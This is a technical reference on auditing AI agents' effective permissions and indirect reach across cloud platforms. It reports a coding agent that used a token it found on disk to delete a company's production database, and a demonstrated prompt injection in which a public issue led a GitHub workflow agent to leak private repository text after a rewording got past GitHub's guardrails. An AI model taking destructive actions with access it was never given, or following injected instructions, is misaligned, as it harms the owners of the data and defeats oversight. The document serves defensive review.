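### The PocketOS deletion

Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder and Railway, which hosted the database, have both published accounts that agree on the main facts.

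In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane, the founder, reports that the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it hit a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found a Railway access token in an unrelated file and sent a `volumeDelete` request directly to Railway's API. Crane says this took nine seconds.

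Railway's account, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that the API accepted the request as it would have accepted one from any script. The token's purpose and its permissions were far apart:

| | Intended use, according to Crane | What the token allowed, according to Railway |
|---|---|---|
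| Operations | Adding and removing custom web domains | Any operation open to the account, including deleting volumes |
| Resources | PocketOS's services | Everything in the account, across all its workspaces |
| Program | Railway's command-line tool | Any program that presented the token |

Any permission in the last column that is not in the middle one is excess. The excess permissions were also part of the agent's effective permissions. Nobody had given the agent this token, but it could read the file containing the token and so could use it. An inventory of the accounts assigned to the agent would not have listed the token.

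Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a safer token. Crane claims that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens for a single workspace or a single project, which can be limited further to one environment. He concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access.

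Crane appears to be wrong about resources and environments, but he may be right about operations. The workspace and project tokens that Abdelwahab describes are limited by where they work, and he does not mention a way to restrict them to managing domains. A fourth option, OAuth, offers finer permissions but is meant for outside applications. If PocketOS's domains belonged to its production services, even a token limited to the production environment might have allowed the agent to delete the production volume. A token limited to the test environment would presumably have prevented the deletion, but it might have been useless for managing those domains.

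Early reports such as heise online's *AI agent deletes data* describe PocketOS working from a three-month-old backup because the newer ones had apparently been deleted with the volume. Railway later recovered the database, and Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that Crane confirmed this. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

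Before the incident, Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour window to the API. A token that could delete volumes in April can presumably still request their deletion, but the owner now has time to cancel it.

Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's hosted MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools, and writes that an agent using it cannot "go rogue". This is true at most of requests that pass through that server. The PocketOS agent called the API directly, and connecting it to the MCP server would not have removed the token from the disk.

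## What an agent can bring about through other identities

The PocketOS agent held the token when it sent the deletion request. An agent can also cause a deletion without holding a credential that allows it, by having a more privileged program send the request. The request then reaches the storage service under that program's identity, so the service checks that program's roles and deletes the files. Even a complete and correct list of the agent's own permissions would not include this deletion.

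### Permission and authority

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission from authority. A program's permissions determine what it may do to objects it can access directly. Its authority covers every effect it can cause, directly or through permitted interactions with other programs.

In their example, Alice has permission to read a password file, but Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission. His authority depends on Alice's permission to read the file, her permission to send him messages, and her behaviour in copying the text. Nobody has broken a rule, and the permission records are the same whether or not Alice sends the copies. An agent's indirect reach is the part of its authority that lies outside its effective permission.

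Whether access counts as permission or authority depends on which system's records the reviewer checks. In the storage service's records, the finance employee has no permission to read invoices, but in the MCP server's records, she has permission to use the invoice tool, which reads them for her. Two reviewers could therefore disagree about her permissions while agreeing that she can read the invoices.

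Design documents often describe systems as following "least privilege", the principle that a program should have only the access it needs. Miller and Shapiro point out that the phrase could mean least permission or least authority. They compare two Unix commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the program receives two names, so it must be able to open any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens both files and passes them to the program, which needs no other access, although on ordinary systems `cat` runs with all the user's access anyway. An invoice tool that accepts any file name is like `cp`, because it must be able to open any file it might be asked for.

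### Four routes

| Route | What the agent needs | Identity the service sees | Where the extra access belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume another role | Permission to take on the role | The other role | E, because the agent obtains a credential |
| Read a stored credential | Read access to the place that holds it | The credential's owner | E, for the same reason |
| Change something that a more privileged process later runs | Write access to a script, template or setting | The process | Indirect reach |
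| Ask another agent to act | Permission to send it a task | The other agent | Indirect reach |

Roles are the easiest of these to trace, because the cloud records who may take them on. But an agent may also be able to give a role to something it creates. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, note that AWS separates permission to launch a virtual machine from permission to pass a particular role to it. Google Cloud has a similar check for attaching a service account. An agent with both AWS permissions could start a machine whose programs have all the role's access, though neither permission lists any data.

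A "read-only" agent can gain write access by reading and using a stored credential, so a reviewer has to know what the agent can read. The risk is greater if the agent also reads untrusted text. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) advises treating AI workflows that process untrusted GitHub content as high-risk if they also have access to secrets, file-reading tools or external communication channels.

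The third route involves a delay, as when an agent edits a script in the afternoon and a scheduled job runs it at night under the job's own identity. The job appears in the storage log, but the agent appears only in the script's edit history. Agents have many such opportunities in automated software pipelines. According to *GitInject* (2026), a study of AI agents in these pipelines, some configurations let an agent trigger further workflows.

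An agent that accepts tasks from another can become a confused deputy. What it will do depends partly on how its language model responds to a request, which a policy record cannot show. The agent's description of itself is not enough either. In A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, each agent publishes a card that lists its skills and how to authenticate to it. Zhu and Wang use the card to identify the agent but require separate evidence of what it can affect.

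### A graph of four principals

Suppose invoice-agent can send tasks to mail-agent and edit the script of report-job, a nightly program that prepares finance reports. Report-job can take on the archive-admin role.

```
invoice-agent --edits its script--> report-job --takes on--> archive-admin
      |
      +--------sends tasks--------> mail-agent
```

Apart from the permissions that the arrows represent, each principal may do the following:

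| Principal | Direct permissions |
|---|---|
| invoice-agent | Read the invoice folder |
| report-job | Read payroll, save files in the invoice folder |
| archive-admin | Delete archived invoices |
| mail-agent | Email any address |

Invoice-agent has one direct permission. To find the most it could bring about, a reviewer follows the arrows and collects the permissions of every principal they lead to:

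Indirect reach = {read payroll, save files in the invoice folder} ∪ {delete archived invoices} ∪ {email any address}

That adds four operations, none of which are in invoice-agent's own E. Deletion is in report-job's E, however, because report-job can obtain archive-admin's credentials.

If invoice-agent causes report-job to read the payroll file, it can learn the contents only if there is a way for them to get back to it, just as Alice needed permission to send messages to Bob. Here, report-job can save a copy in the invoice folder, where invoice-agent can read it.

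This calculation assumes that every program might do anything it is allowed to do. Miller and Shapiro show that an analyst who knows how some of the programs behave can calculate a tighter limit. If report-job runs only scripts that a person has approved, the first arrow disappears, and the only thing invoice-agent can still do indirectly is email any address. If mail-agent's code also rejects addresses outside the company, invoice-agent can email only internal addresses. The reviewer then has to verify both checks, because the tighter limit depends on them.

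### What no algorithm can decide

Following arrows is easy when the graph does not change, but in 1976 Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied systems in which permissions can change. Their model is a table with a row for each principal and a column for each resource, and each cell lists the principal's rights over the resource. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes principals and resources. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it.

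They asked whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, could put a particular right into a cell that lacked it. They proved that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every system the model can describe. Commands can keep creating principals and resources, so the table can grow without limit. Someone could therefore choose commands that use the table as the memory of a computer running any given program, and that leak the right exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that could always detect the leak could also determine whether any given program ever stops, which Turing had proved impossible.

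Particular systems can still be analysed despite this result, though Miller and Shapiro complain that people often misread it as ruling that out. They say it shows that designing undecidable rules is possible, "indeed, depressingly easy", and cite at least three protection systems for which researchers had shown that the question can be decided. It can also be decided for the invoice graph, which has four principals and no way to add arrows, so a search ends once it has visited each of them.

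Real cloud accounts are harder to analyze because an agent might be able to create roles or edit policies. A reviewer can still get a cautious answer by assuming that such an agent would grant itself everything those permissions let it grant. If the agent still couldn't perform a forbidden operation, the reviewer can reliably rule that operation out. Otherwise, the reviewer can conclude only that the operation may be possible, because it may depend on a program doing something that the program never does in practice.

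A bounded search, by contrast, is more reliable when it finds a path than when it finds none. Suppose a tool looks for paths of up to four steps from an agent to the payroll file. A reviewer can check by hand each step of any path it finds, but if it finds none, a five-step path may still exist. Using both methods leaves only the cases that neither settles for closer study, though neither will find a connection missing from the records, such as one created by a token in an unrelated file.

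### Permissions that combine

An agent that may read private records and post on a public page can publish the records, but comparing E with D reveals this only if D forbids the combination. To apply such a rule, the reviewer checks whether the agent can bring about every operation in the combination, through either effective permission or indirect reach. Invoice-agent could fail this check if the rule forbids combining access to payroll data with outside email, even though those permissions belong to two other principals.

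Twenty permissions make 190 pairs, so sorting permissions by kind is quicker than checking every pair. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, looks for three things: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". It matters because of prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions that somebody has hidden in text it reads. Willison describes a 2025 demonstration by researchers Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner in which GitHub's official MCP server supplied all three. An issue (a public report or request) in one repository led an agent to reveal private information about its user.

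The tools can also come from different servers. One threat in *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, is that individually harmless tools can together form a path for leaking data. The paper assigns the remedy to the host application, which makes sense because one server generally cannot see what the agent does with another. It also describes an early-2025 GitHub case as the work of real attackers. If this is the case Willison describes as a demonstration by researchers, his account is more specific.

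### The GitHub Agentic Workflows demonstration

On 6 July 2026, Levi, in *GitLost*, described a similar leak that he and colleagues at the security company Noma had produced. GitHub Agentic Workflows lets a team describe a task in plain language, which an AI agent then carries out within GitHub's automation service. The workflow in the demonstration ran whenever somebody assigned an issue. Three of its permissions mattered:

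| What the agent could do | Ordinary use | Part in the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issue's title and text | Sort and answer requests | Brought in a stranger's instructions |
| Read the organization's other repositories, including private ones | Answer questions that involve several projects | Supplied private text |
| Comment on the issue | Reply to the person who opened it | Published the text |

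In a public repository, the researchers opened an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive. The agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents as a public comment. According to Levi, the person who opened the issue needed no credentials or access to the organization. GitHub had guardrails against such leaks, but a change of wording got past them.

The agent stayed within its permissions. GitHub explains that workflows are read-only by default and make changes only through "safe outputs", which are pre-approved operations such as adding a comment. These controls limit which operations the agent can perform, but a comment can still contain private text.

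The account name in Levi's evidence suggests that the researchers used their own repositories, so this was a demonstration and not a known theft. The agent had private text to leak only because someone had given the workflow access to private repositories as well as its own public one.

An operator could prevent this leak, however the model responded, by removing the agent's access to private repositories. The Next Web's *GitLost* reports that the researchers believe no change to the code can fix the flaw, which may be right about making a model ignore every malicious instruction. But Levi himself, quoted in *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, attributes the problem to a mismatch between where the agent's permissions apply and where its inputs come from.

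Another approach is to restrict the agent's inputs. GitHub Next's *Agentic Workflows* describes a filter that ranks content by its author and by whether a maintainer has endorsed it, with merged code at the top and contributions from newcomers lower down. A workflow that ignored unapproved content would presumably have ignored the researchers' issue, but one that sorts bug reports from the public has to read unapproved content.

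GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available on 28 October. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, reports that workflow authors can require a person to review changes before a separate job applies them. Rojas also describes enclaves, which are isolated environments designed to prevent leaks in workflows that use several repositories. Enclaves address the combination of operations more directly than limiting each operation does, though Rojas's description of them comes from other coverage of the release.

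### Resources acquired while the agent runs

An agent may also finish a task with more access than it had when the reviewer examined it. A tool call can return a new credential, open an account, start a virtual machine or create another agent. Any new credential the agent can use may add to E.

Zhu and Wang argue that approving such a request does not settle whether the agent should be able to use what comes back. In their example, a task may spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only machine. The machine arrives with an administrator credential and access to outside networks, but checks on the purchase would find nothing wrong because the price, payment and delivery are all correct.

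Their proposed system, published in September 2026, divides an acquisition into six steps:

1. **Propose:** the agent asks for a resource, and the system checks the request.
2. **Reserve:** the system sets aside any money or quota that the request needs.
3. **Dispatch:** it sends the request to the provider.
4. **Quarantine:** a broker, a program between the agent and the provider, receives the resource and withholds its credentials from the agent.
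5. **Resolve:** the system reads the provider's records to find out what the resource can do.
6. **Activate:** the system decides whether the agent may have this resource in addition to everything it already holds. If so, the agent receives a reference that works only through the broker.

The broker also checks each later use and issues a permit that works once.

The decision at the last step is based on all the active resources together, represented as a graph. A rule can therefore allow an agent to hold a credential for reading sensitive data or one for publishing, but not both. Another rule might allow only one active worker. If an agent tried to enrol four free workers under four names, a spending limit would not stop it, but this rule would, because the system traces the names to the same controller. A refund doesn't make room for another worker, since the agent may still hold a working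 credential.

The rules must also be "downward closed", which means that removing resources from an accepted set never breaks a rule. Zhu and Wang cite the 1976 undecidability result and avoid the problem by restricting the system to a finite list of registered ways to acquire resources, so every check is certain to finish.

They tested the design in several ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 20 acceptable acquisitions, across five kinds of resource | Accepted all 20 |
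| 40 unsafe acquisitions, across the same five kinds | Rejected all 40: 5 at delivery, 25 at activation and 10 at use |
| 54 calls through MCP client components from the Codex and Gemini coding agents | Completed all 54 |
| 18 cases that combined those calls with local software containers | Completed both acceptable cases; none of the 16 unsafe ones caused an unauthorized start |

Zhu and Wang also ran six simpler checks, each using only part of the information, such as the price or the OAuth scope. All six accepted all 60 acquisitions in the first two rows, because the researchers had built the cases to pass those checks. The result shows that a price or scope is not enough to determine what the returned resource can do, but it does not measure how often real systems make this mistake.

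The tests did not involve a cloud provider, a live deployment or a language model choosing actions. A typical case took about two milliseconds to process, not counting storage, network and provider delays.

Zhu and Wang also prove eight safety properties, which hold only under eleven assumptions. The most demanding assumption is that every acquisition and later use passes through the broker. Their profile for coding agents excludes general shell commands and direct network access, so it would not cover an agent that finds a token on disk and calls a provider's API directly, as the PocketOS agent did.

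The system also needs reliable information about each resource. Zhu and Wang checked 32 pieces of public documentation, most of them from agent and payment protocols, for the 39 facts that their activation decision uses. Of the 1,248 entries (39 facts for each of the 32 pieces), 1,230 were unavailable, so an operator would have to get most of these facts from the provider or work them out separately. If a required fact is missing and the system cannot put a safe upper limit on it, the resource stays in quarantine, and the agent cannot use it even for legitimate work.

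## How to review an agent or tool server

To find out what an agent can do, a reviewer has to combine what the developers know about its tools, what the cloud administrators know about its roles, and what the business owner knows about its purpose. The order of the work matters because a reviewer who misidentifies the acting account will spend the later steps examining the wrong one.

1. List the components and every credential each one can use, including keys in environment variables, saved sign-ins and secrets that a program can fetch.
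2. Confirm which identity the receiver sees on each leg, using a token or a log instead of the design document.
3. Collect that identity's role assignments, including those it inherits and those it gets through groups.
4. Work out what the assignments allow once the service has applied its limits and denials.
5. Read each tool's code and write down the operations it can send and the resources it can name.
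6. Trace what the component could cause through other principals.
7. Send a few harmless requests, including some that the service should refuse.
8. Compare the result with the documented purpose.
9. Record the findings, the gaps, the owner and the date.

For the first step, AWS suggests tagging every role meant for agents, for example with the key "Usage" and the value "Agent", so that a security team can list them across accounts. The list will omit untagged roles, such as a developer's own role that she lets her coding assistant use. A reviewer therefore also needs the agents' configuration files, which name the cloud profile each MCP server uses.

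Michael Scott, the security chief of the data-access company Immuta, starts with the second step. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, he says he first wants to know which identity an agent operates under, and whether that identity is dedicated to the agent or based on a user's permissions.

### Five grades of evidence

A review record is more useful if each finding has a grade that shows where it came from. Without a grade, readers can't tell whether a reviewer who wrote "the agent cannot delete files" read a design document or tried a deletion. The five grades below are specific to this reference.

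| Grade | Source | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | A design document, a tool description or the owner's answer | Whether anybody set the system up that way |
| Configured | Role assignments, policies or code that the reviewer read | How several records combine, or what unseen records contain |
| Computed | A calculation from those records, by hand or with a tool | The effect of anything the calculation left out |
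| Tested | A request that the reviewer sent through the deployed component | Other requests, other conditions or later dates |
| Observed | Logs of ordinary use | Operations that the component could carry out but has not |

The later grades are not always better. A successful test proves only that the service allowed one operation on one resource at one moment. A calculation can cover thousands of such pairs but may rest on a wrong assumption. A reviewer can use the calculation to find the pairs that matter and then test a few of them.

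Refusals are harder to interpret than successes. If the storage service rejects a request, the cause may be a missing permission, an expired token, a firewall or a misspelt file name. The reviewer should read the error message and, if possible, show that an account with the right role can make the same request from the same place.

Logs can understate an agent's permissions. Suppose an agent's log for the past 90 days shows 12,000 reads and no deletions. This is good evidence that the agent can read, but it does not show that deletion is forbidden, because the agent may never have tried it.

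Sometimes a reviewer can't see the policies. For example, a company that connects its agent to a supplier's MCP server can usually inspect the connection between client and server, but not the supplier's own credentials. The right finding is then "not established", because "no access found" would imply that the agent's access is limited when the reviewer was unable to check.

### A contract agent in Azure

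Suppose a company's legal department has an agent that finds contracts. According to its design document, the agent "runs as contract-reader and lists and reads blobs in the `contracts` container". (In Azure storage, a blob is a stored file, and a container is a top-level folder in a storage account.) The agent calls an MCP server with three tools, which list, read and write blobs.

The reviewer searches the server's settings, environment variables and mounted secrets, and finds only one storage credential, the managed identity contract-reader. The reviewer finds no storage account key, and such a key would allow access regardless of the identity's roles.

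To confirm which identity the agent uses, she asks it to read a test file. The storage log shows contract-reader's ID next to the read, so the documented identity is correct in this case.

She then looks up that identity's Azure roles by running `az role assignment list --assignee`, followed by the identity's ID. The result is an empty list.

The test read has just succeeded, so contract-reader has permissions that this result doesn't show. Microsoft's *List Azure role assignments using Azure CLI* explains part of the discrepancy. By default, the command shows assignments for the current subscription but not for the levels below it, such as individual storage accounts. Adding `--all` includes the lower levels, and `--include-inherited` includes the levels above.

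The list is still empty with both options because the roles belong to a group. Microsoft documents an `--include-groups` option for users, but its instructions for managed identities do not mention it. *Get-AzRoleAssignment* describes the equivalent option in PowerShell, Microsoft's other command-line tool, as "Supported only for a user principal", which excludes an agent's identity.

The reviewer therefore looks up contract-reader's groups in the directory and finds one, legal-automation. She runs the query again with the group's ID and gets four rows, one for each storage account on which the group holds Storage Blob Data Contributor. Each account has five containers. If legal-automation belonged to another group, she would have to repeat the query for that group too.

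Azure's web portal omits different information. According to Microsoft's *List Azure role assignments using the Azure portal*, the "Check access" pane shows a principal's access at the chosen level and anything inherited from above, but not assignments at lower levels. It would show none of the four rows if opened for the whole subscription. The pane does show deny assignments, so the reviewer opens it for each of the four accounts and finds none.

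Three more limits apply to Azure's lists:

- A principal's list in the portal contains only assignments that the reviewer has permission to read.
- Roles that an outside service provider has authorized through Azure Lighthouse, a service for managing other companies' resources, do not appear.
- Some assignments are "eligible", which means that they grant nothing until somebody activates them, and others have a start date in the future.

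The first limit affects this review. The company has a second subscription, which the reviewer cannot read, and legal-automation may hold roles there.

### Counting the pairs

The reviewer counts four operations in each container (list, read, write and delete), and the group's role allows all four in 20 containers. She reads the code of the three tools and finds that each accepts any account and container name as text, so the tools can also reach all 20.

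| | Operations | Containers | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented purpose | List, read | 1 | 2 |
| What the tools can reach | List, read, write | 20 | 60 |
| What the credential allows | List, read, write, delete | 20 | 80 |

The credential allows every pair that the tools can reach, so E has 60 pairs. The excess is 58 pairs, of which 20 are for writing, one for each container, and 38 are for listing and reading in the 19 containers that the document does not mention.

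The remaining 20 pairs are deletions, which are outside E only because no tool sends a delete request and the reviewer found no other way for the agent to use the credential. If a developer added a tool that runs shell commands, E would grow to 80 pairs without any change to the role or the identity.

The code can also limit what the tools can reach. If the developers had fixed the container's name in the code, the same three tools could reach only three pairs, even though the role would still allow 80, and the only excess pair would be writing to `contracts`.

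These counts depend on how the reviewer divides the operations. Microsoft's definition of Storage Blob Data Contributor uses one permission for both reading and listing blobs, which the design document names as separate operations. The role also allows operations outside the count of four. A program with the role can delete an entire container, change a container's metadata, and move a blob to another path. It can also obtain a "user delegation key" and use it to create a shared access signature, which can give somebody else access to the files.

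The number of pairs helps a reviewer check that she has covered every container, but it does not measure danger. Reading one container of personnel files may matter more than writing to ten containers of public images, so the owner has to judge which of the 58 pairs would do harm.

### Harmless tests

The reviewer now checks the calculation with a few requests. She creates small test files with invented contents so that no request touches a real contract. She sends every request through the deployed server, since a test from her own computer might use her own sign-in.

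| Request | What the calculation predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read a test file in `contracts` | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read a test file in a second account | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write a new test file in the second account | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read a test file in a fifth account, where the group has no role | Refused | Refused, with an authorization error |

The second and third results matter most because the design document implies the service would refuse both requests. The fourth shows that the server doesn't have access to everything.

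She does not test deletion, because no tool can send a delete request and she would have to use contract-reader's credential outside the server. She therefore leaves the deletion finding at "computed", which is strong enough here because the role definition lists the permission and she found no deny assignment.

For step 6, she looks for programs that use files the agent can change. A nightly import job reads everything in a container called `incoming`, which the agent can write to. The job runs under another account, and the job's owner has not yet said what that account may do.

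### The finished record

| Item | Finding | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Documented purpose | List and read blobs in `contracts` (2 pairs) | Stated |
| Documented identity | contract-reader | Stated |
| Identity on the client-to-server leg | The agent's own identity, with no employee named | Observed |
| Identity on the server-to-service leg | contract-reader | Observed |
| Other storage credentials | None in settings, environment variables or mounted secrets | Configured |
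| Direct roles | None in the subscription reviewed | Configured |
| Roles through groups | Storage Blob Data Contributor on four accounts, through legal-automation | Configured |
| What the credential allows | 80 pairs, plus container deletion and user delegation keys | Computed |
| What the tools can reach | 60 pairs | Computed; 3 pairs tested |
| Excess permission | 58 pairs: 20 for writing, 38 for listing or reading | Computed; 2 pairs tested |
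| Blocked only by the lack of a tool | 20 pairs for deleting | Computed |
| Roles in the second subscription | Not established | None |
| Effects through the import job | Not established | None |
| Conclusion | Effective permission exceeds the documented purpose | Computed and tested |
| Owner | Head of legal operations | Stated |
| Date of review | 5 October 2026 | |
| Next review | 5 January 2027, or earlier if the tools, group or purpose change | |

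The agent has excess permissions despite the two gaps, because roles in the second subscription could add to the excess but would not cancel the roles already found. If the known roles had matched the agent's purpose exactly, the reviewer could not have ruled out excess permissions without knowing the roles in the second subscription.

The owner should be a person who can decide what the agent is for. Microsoft recommends giving each agent a named owner and an explicit purpose, and requiring a new approval when its workflow changes materially.

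### AWS's policy simulator

On AWS, the IAM policy simulator can help calculate effective permissions. It takes a principal, an operation and a resource, and reports whether the policies would allow the request (AWS, *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator*). It doesn't send the request to the real service, so a reviewer can safely check whether a deletion would be allowed. For most kinds of policy, it also identifies the statement that decided the result.

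The answer can be wrong in either direction:

| Situation | Simulated result | Likely result of a real request |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer leaves out a context key that a policy tests | Refused | May be allowed |
| A resource control policy forbids the operation | May be allowed | Refused |
| The bucket belongs to another account, and the reviewer uses the web console | May be allowed | Refused unless that account's bucket policy also allows it |

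The first row affects rules about MCP. AWS's *How to simulate policies* states that a simulation with a missing context key returns an implicit deny. If the reviewer leaves `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` empty to imitate a direct request, she may therefore see a refusal where AWS would allow the deletion. She should run the simulation twice, with the key set to "true" and then to "false".

AWS fills in some facts about the principal and the organization automatically, but the reviewer must supply the rest. She cannot set a condition key in the web console if it appears only in a service control policy. For security reasons, AWS also doesn't show which statement in such a policy caused a refusal.

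The third row comes from a test by Akaike (2026), in *IAM Policy Simulator has migrated to the IAM console with added features*. The console has no field for the account that owns a bucket, so it treats another company's bucket as the reviewer's own. Through the command line, Akaike could specify the owner's account and supply the bucket's policy. The simulator then returned separate decisions for the role's policy and the bucket's policy, and returned a denial for a second role that the bucket's policy did not mention.

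According to AWS's guide, the simulation of resource-based policies "isn't supported for IAM roles". This limit may apply only to the console, because the note appears in the console instructions and Akaike's command-line test worked with roles. This matters for agents because they usually act through roles.

Reviewers may also need to repeat older simulations. Akaike reports that the simulator did not correctly evaluate service control policies with conditions until the July 2026 update. A record from the spring that relies on a simulated regional restriction may therefore be wrong, even if nobody has changed the policies. The update also added ways to test a custom set of service control policies through the command line.

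The simulator does not cover every remaining difference. AWS warns about policies on private network connections, roles that assume other roles, and multiple resource-based policies on one resource. It recommends checking important results against the live environment.

### Access Analyzer and automated reasoning

A simulation tests only the requests that the reviewer specifies. To show that no role except invoice-agent can delete invoices, she would have to simulate every combination of role, file and conditions. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer instead uses a system called Zelkova, which, according to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, translates policies into logical statements and passes them to solvers, programs that search for values that make a formula true.

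Let r stand for any possible request, and let Allowed(r) be true when the policies allow it. The claim about invoices can then become a search for a counterexample:

Allowed(r) and operation(r) = Delete and role(r) ≠ invoice-agent

If the solver finds a request that makes all three parts true, the claim is false and the request is a counterexample. If the solver proves that no such request exists, the claim holds for every request that the formula can describe. A reviewer can also use the solver to compare two policies, by searching for a request that the new policy allows and the old one refuses.

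The proof covers only the policies in the formula. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) describes IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, a research tool that models several AWS policy types together, including boundaries and organization policies. The paper deals with information flow between connected devices, which it says earlier work on cloud policies for such devices had not verified. The distinction between access and information flow also matters for agents, because a proof that a stranger cannot read a private file does not show that an agent will not read it and post its contents in public.

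Access Analyzer offers three separate analyses:

| Analysis | Question | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| External access | Can anybody outside the account or organization reach this resource? | Covers one region at a time; ignores the outsider's own policies |
| Internal access | Which users and roles inside can reach the selected resources? | Covers only resources that somebody selected |
| Unused access | Which roles, keys and permissions has nobody used for a set number of days? | Measures use, not need |

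The internal analysis comes closest to a review of effective permissions. AWS (2025) introduced it in June 2025 for storage buckets and two kinds of database, with daily checks. It combines identity-based and resource-based policies with boundaries and the organization's policies, so it can reveal a role that gains access through a bucket policy. AWS does not list session policies among the analysis's inputs, so an agent that opens a narrow session for each tool would presumably appear with its role's wider permissions.

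An empty result may mean that nobody has access, or that the bucket isn't on the list of selected resources. The internal analysis doesn't run for organizations with more than 70,000 users and roles. For external access, a changed policy can take up to 30 minutes to appear, and a changed resource control policy up to 24 hours. AWS requires a separate external analyzer in each region that a company uses.

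The external analysis is designed to report a finding, which may be false, when it can't fully determine whether a statement grants outside access. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer error findings* explains that an error finding instead means the analyzer couldn't finish checking a resource, or a particular pair of principal and resource. The reviewer should record that pair as "not established".

*Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025) notes that the literature covers AWS's tools well but includes little work dedicated to Azure. The paper also mentions IAM Lens, an independent program that evaluates AWS policies offline.

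### Google Cloud and Kubernetes

Google Cloud divides the work between two tools. Policy Analyzer is for broad questions, such as which principals can read a bucket or which resources an agent's account can reach. It can expand groups, which would have saved the Azure reviewer a step. But it analyzes allow policies, so it can report access that a deny policy or a principal access boundary blocks.

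Policy Troubleshooter checks whether one principal has one permission on one resource, taking deny policies and boundaries into account. A reviewer can use Policy Analyzer to find suspicious pairs and Policy Troubleshooter to check them. If she isn't allowed to read a relevant policy or a group's membership, the result may be unknown, which again means "not established".

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs in containers, has a simple yes-or-no check. If the agent runs under a service account called contract-agent in the "legal" namespace (a named section of the system), the reviewer can ask whether it may delete secrets there:

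`kubectl auth can-i delete secrets -n legal --as=system:serviceaccount:legal:contract-agent`

Without `--as`, the command checks the reviewer's own account, and an administrator will see "yes" to almost everything. To use `--as`, the reviewer needs permission to impersonate the agent's account.

A "yes" means that Kubernetes' authorization rules allow the operation, but a later check called admission control can still reject a request to create, change or delete something. The answer covers only Kubernetes, so a program that gets a "no" for deleting secrets may still be able to delete files through a cloud role. Adding `--list` prints a summary of permissions, but the summary can be incomplete if the system relies on an outside service for authorization.

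### What the logs need to contain

Logs help to confirm the acting identity and to reconstruct what happened after an incident. Microsoft recommends recording:

- the agent's identity, the role it used and the effective scope of its access
- the resource and the action
- the user for whom the agent acted, if there was one
- the time, and a correlation ID that links the records of different programs

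A single log seldom has all of this. In the contract case, the storage log shows contract-reader, the file and the operation. The MCP server's log shows the tool, and only the chat application records which employee asked. A correlation ID, which each program records and passes on, would let the reviewer join the three records without matching timestamps.

A log of the model's replies cannot replace records of the tool calls and the downstream services' decisions. Microsoft calls an audit trail that omits them useless for forensics.

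CloudTrail, AWS's main log, distinguishes management events, such as creating a bucket, from data events, such as reading a file. According to AWS, requests that its managed MCP servers send to other services are classified as data events, which CloudTrail records only if the customer enables data-event logging. If that logging is off, a search for an agent's file deletions will find nothing, even if the agent has deleted files.

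When data-event logging is on, the identity section of a log entry still shows the developer's role, but the `invokedBy`, `sourceIPAddress` and `userAgent` fields contain the MCP server's name, such as `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com`. A reviewer can search those fields to separate the agent's MCP requests, though not its shell commands, from the developer's own work.

A company that runs its own MCP server has to add session tags to get a similar result. CloudTrail records the tags only when the server assumes its role, so the reviewer finds that event, notes the session name and searches for other requests from the same session.

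Before relying on a log, the reviewer can test it by reading a harmless file through the MCP server and checking whether the log records the read. If it doesn't, the absence of deletions from the log is not evidence that nothing was deleted.

### Guidance from OWASP, NIST and AWS

OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes advice on software security, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. One of the risks is "Identity and Privilege Abuse", which includes agents that inherit too much access from a user or keep credentials after a task has ended. A reviewer can use this entry to check whether each agent has its own identity, whether its access is limited to the task, and when that access expires. The list is community guidance on common risks, not a certification scheme, so a claim that an agent "complies with OWASP" does not show what the agent can do.

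In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper on software and AI agent identity. The paper proposed a demonstration project and asked for public comments on how organizations should identify agents, authorize them and trace their actions. These questions are useful for a review, but the paper does not set requirements.

NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is older and more definite. Its least-privilege control covers both users and the programs that act for them. Under a related control, organizations review privileges at intervals they choose and remove those no longer needed. The catalogue does not set an interval for AI agents. US federal agencies must apply it to their systems, while most private companies use it voluntarily.

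AWS's security guidance recommends reviewing agents' roles quarterly. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* warns against copying the annual schedule that companies often use for employees, because an agent's permissions can change much faster as developers add tools and prompts. It also describes how access grows between reviews when someone sees an "access denied" error and adds the missing permission without asking whether the agent should have been making that request.

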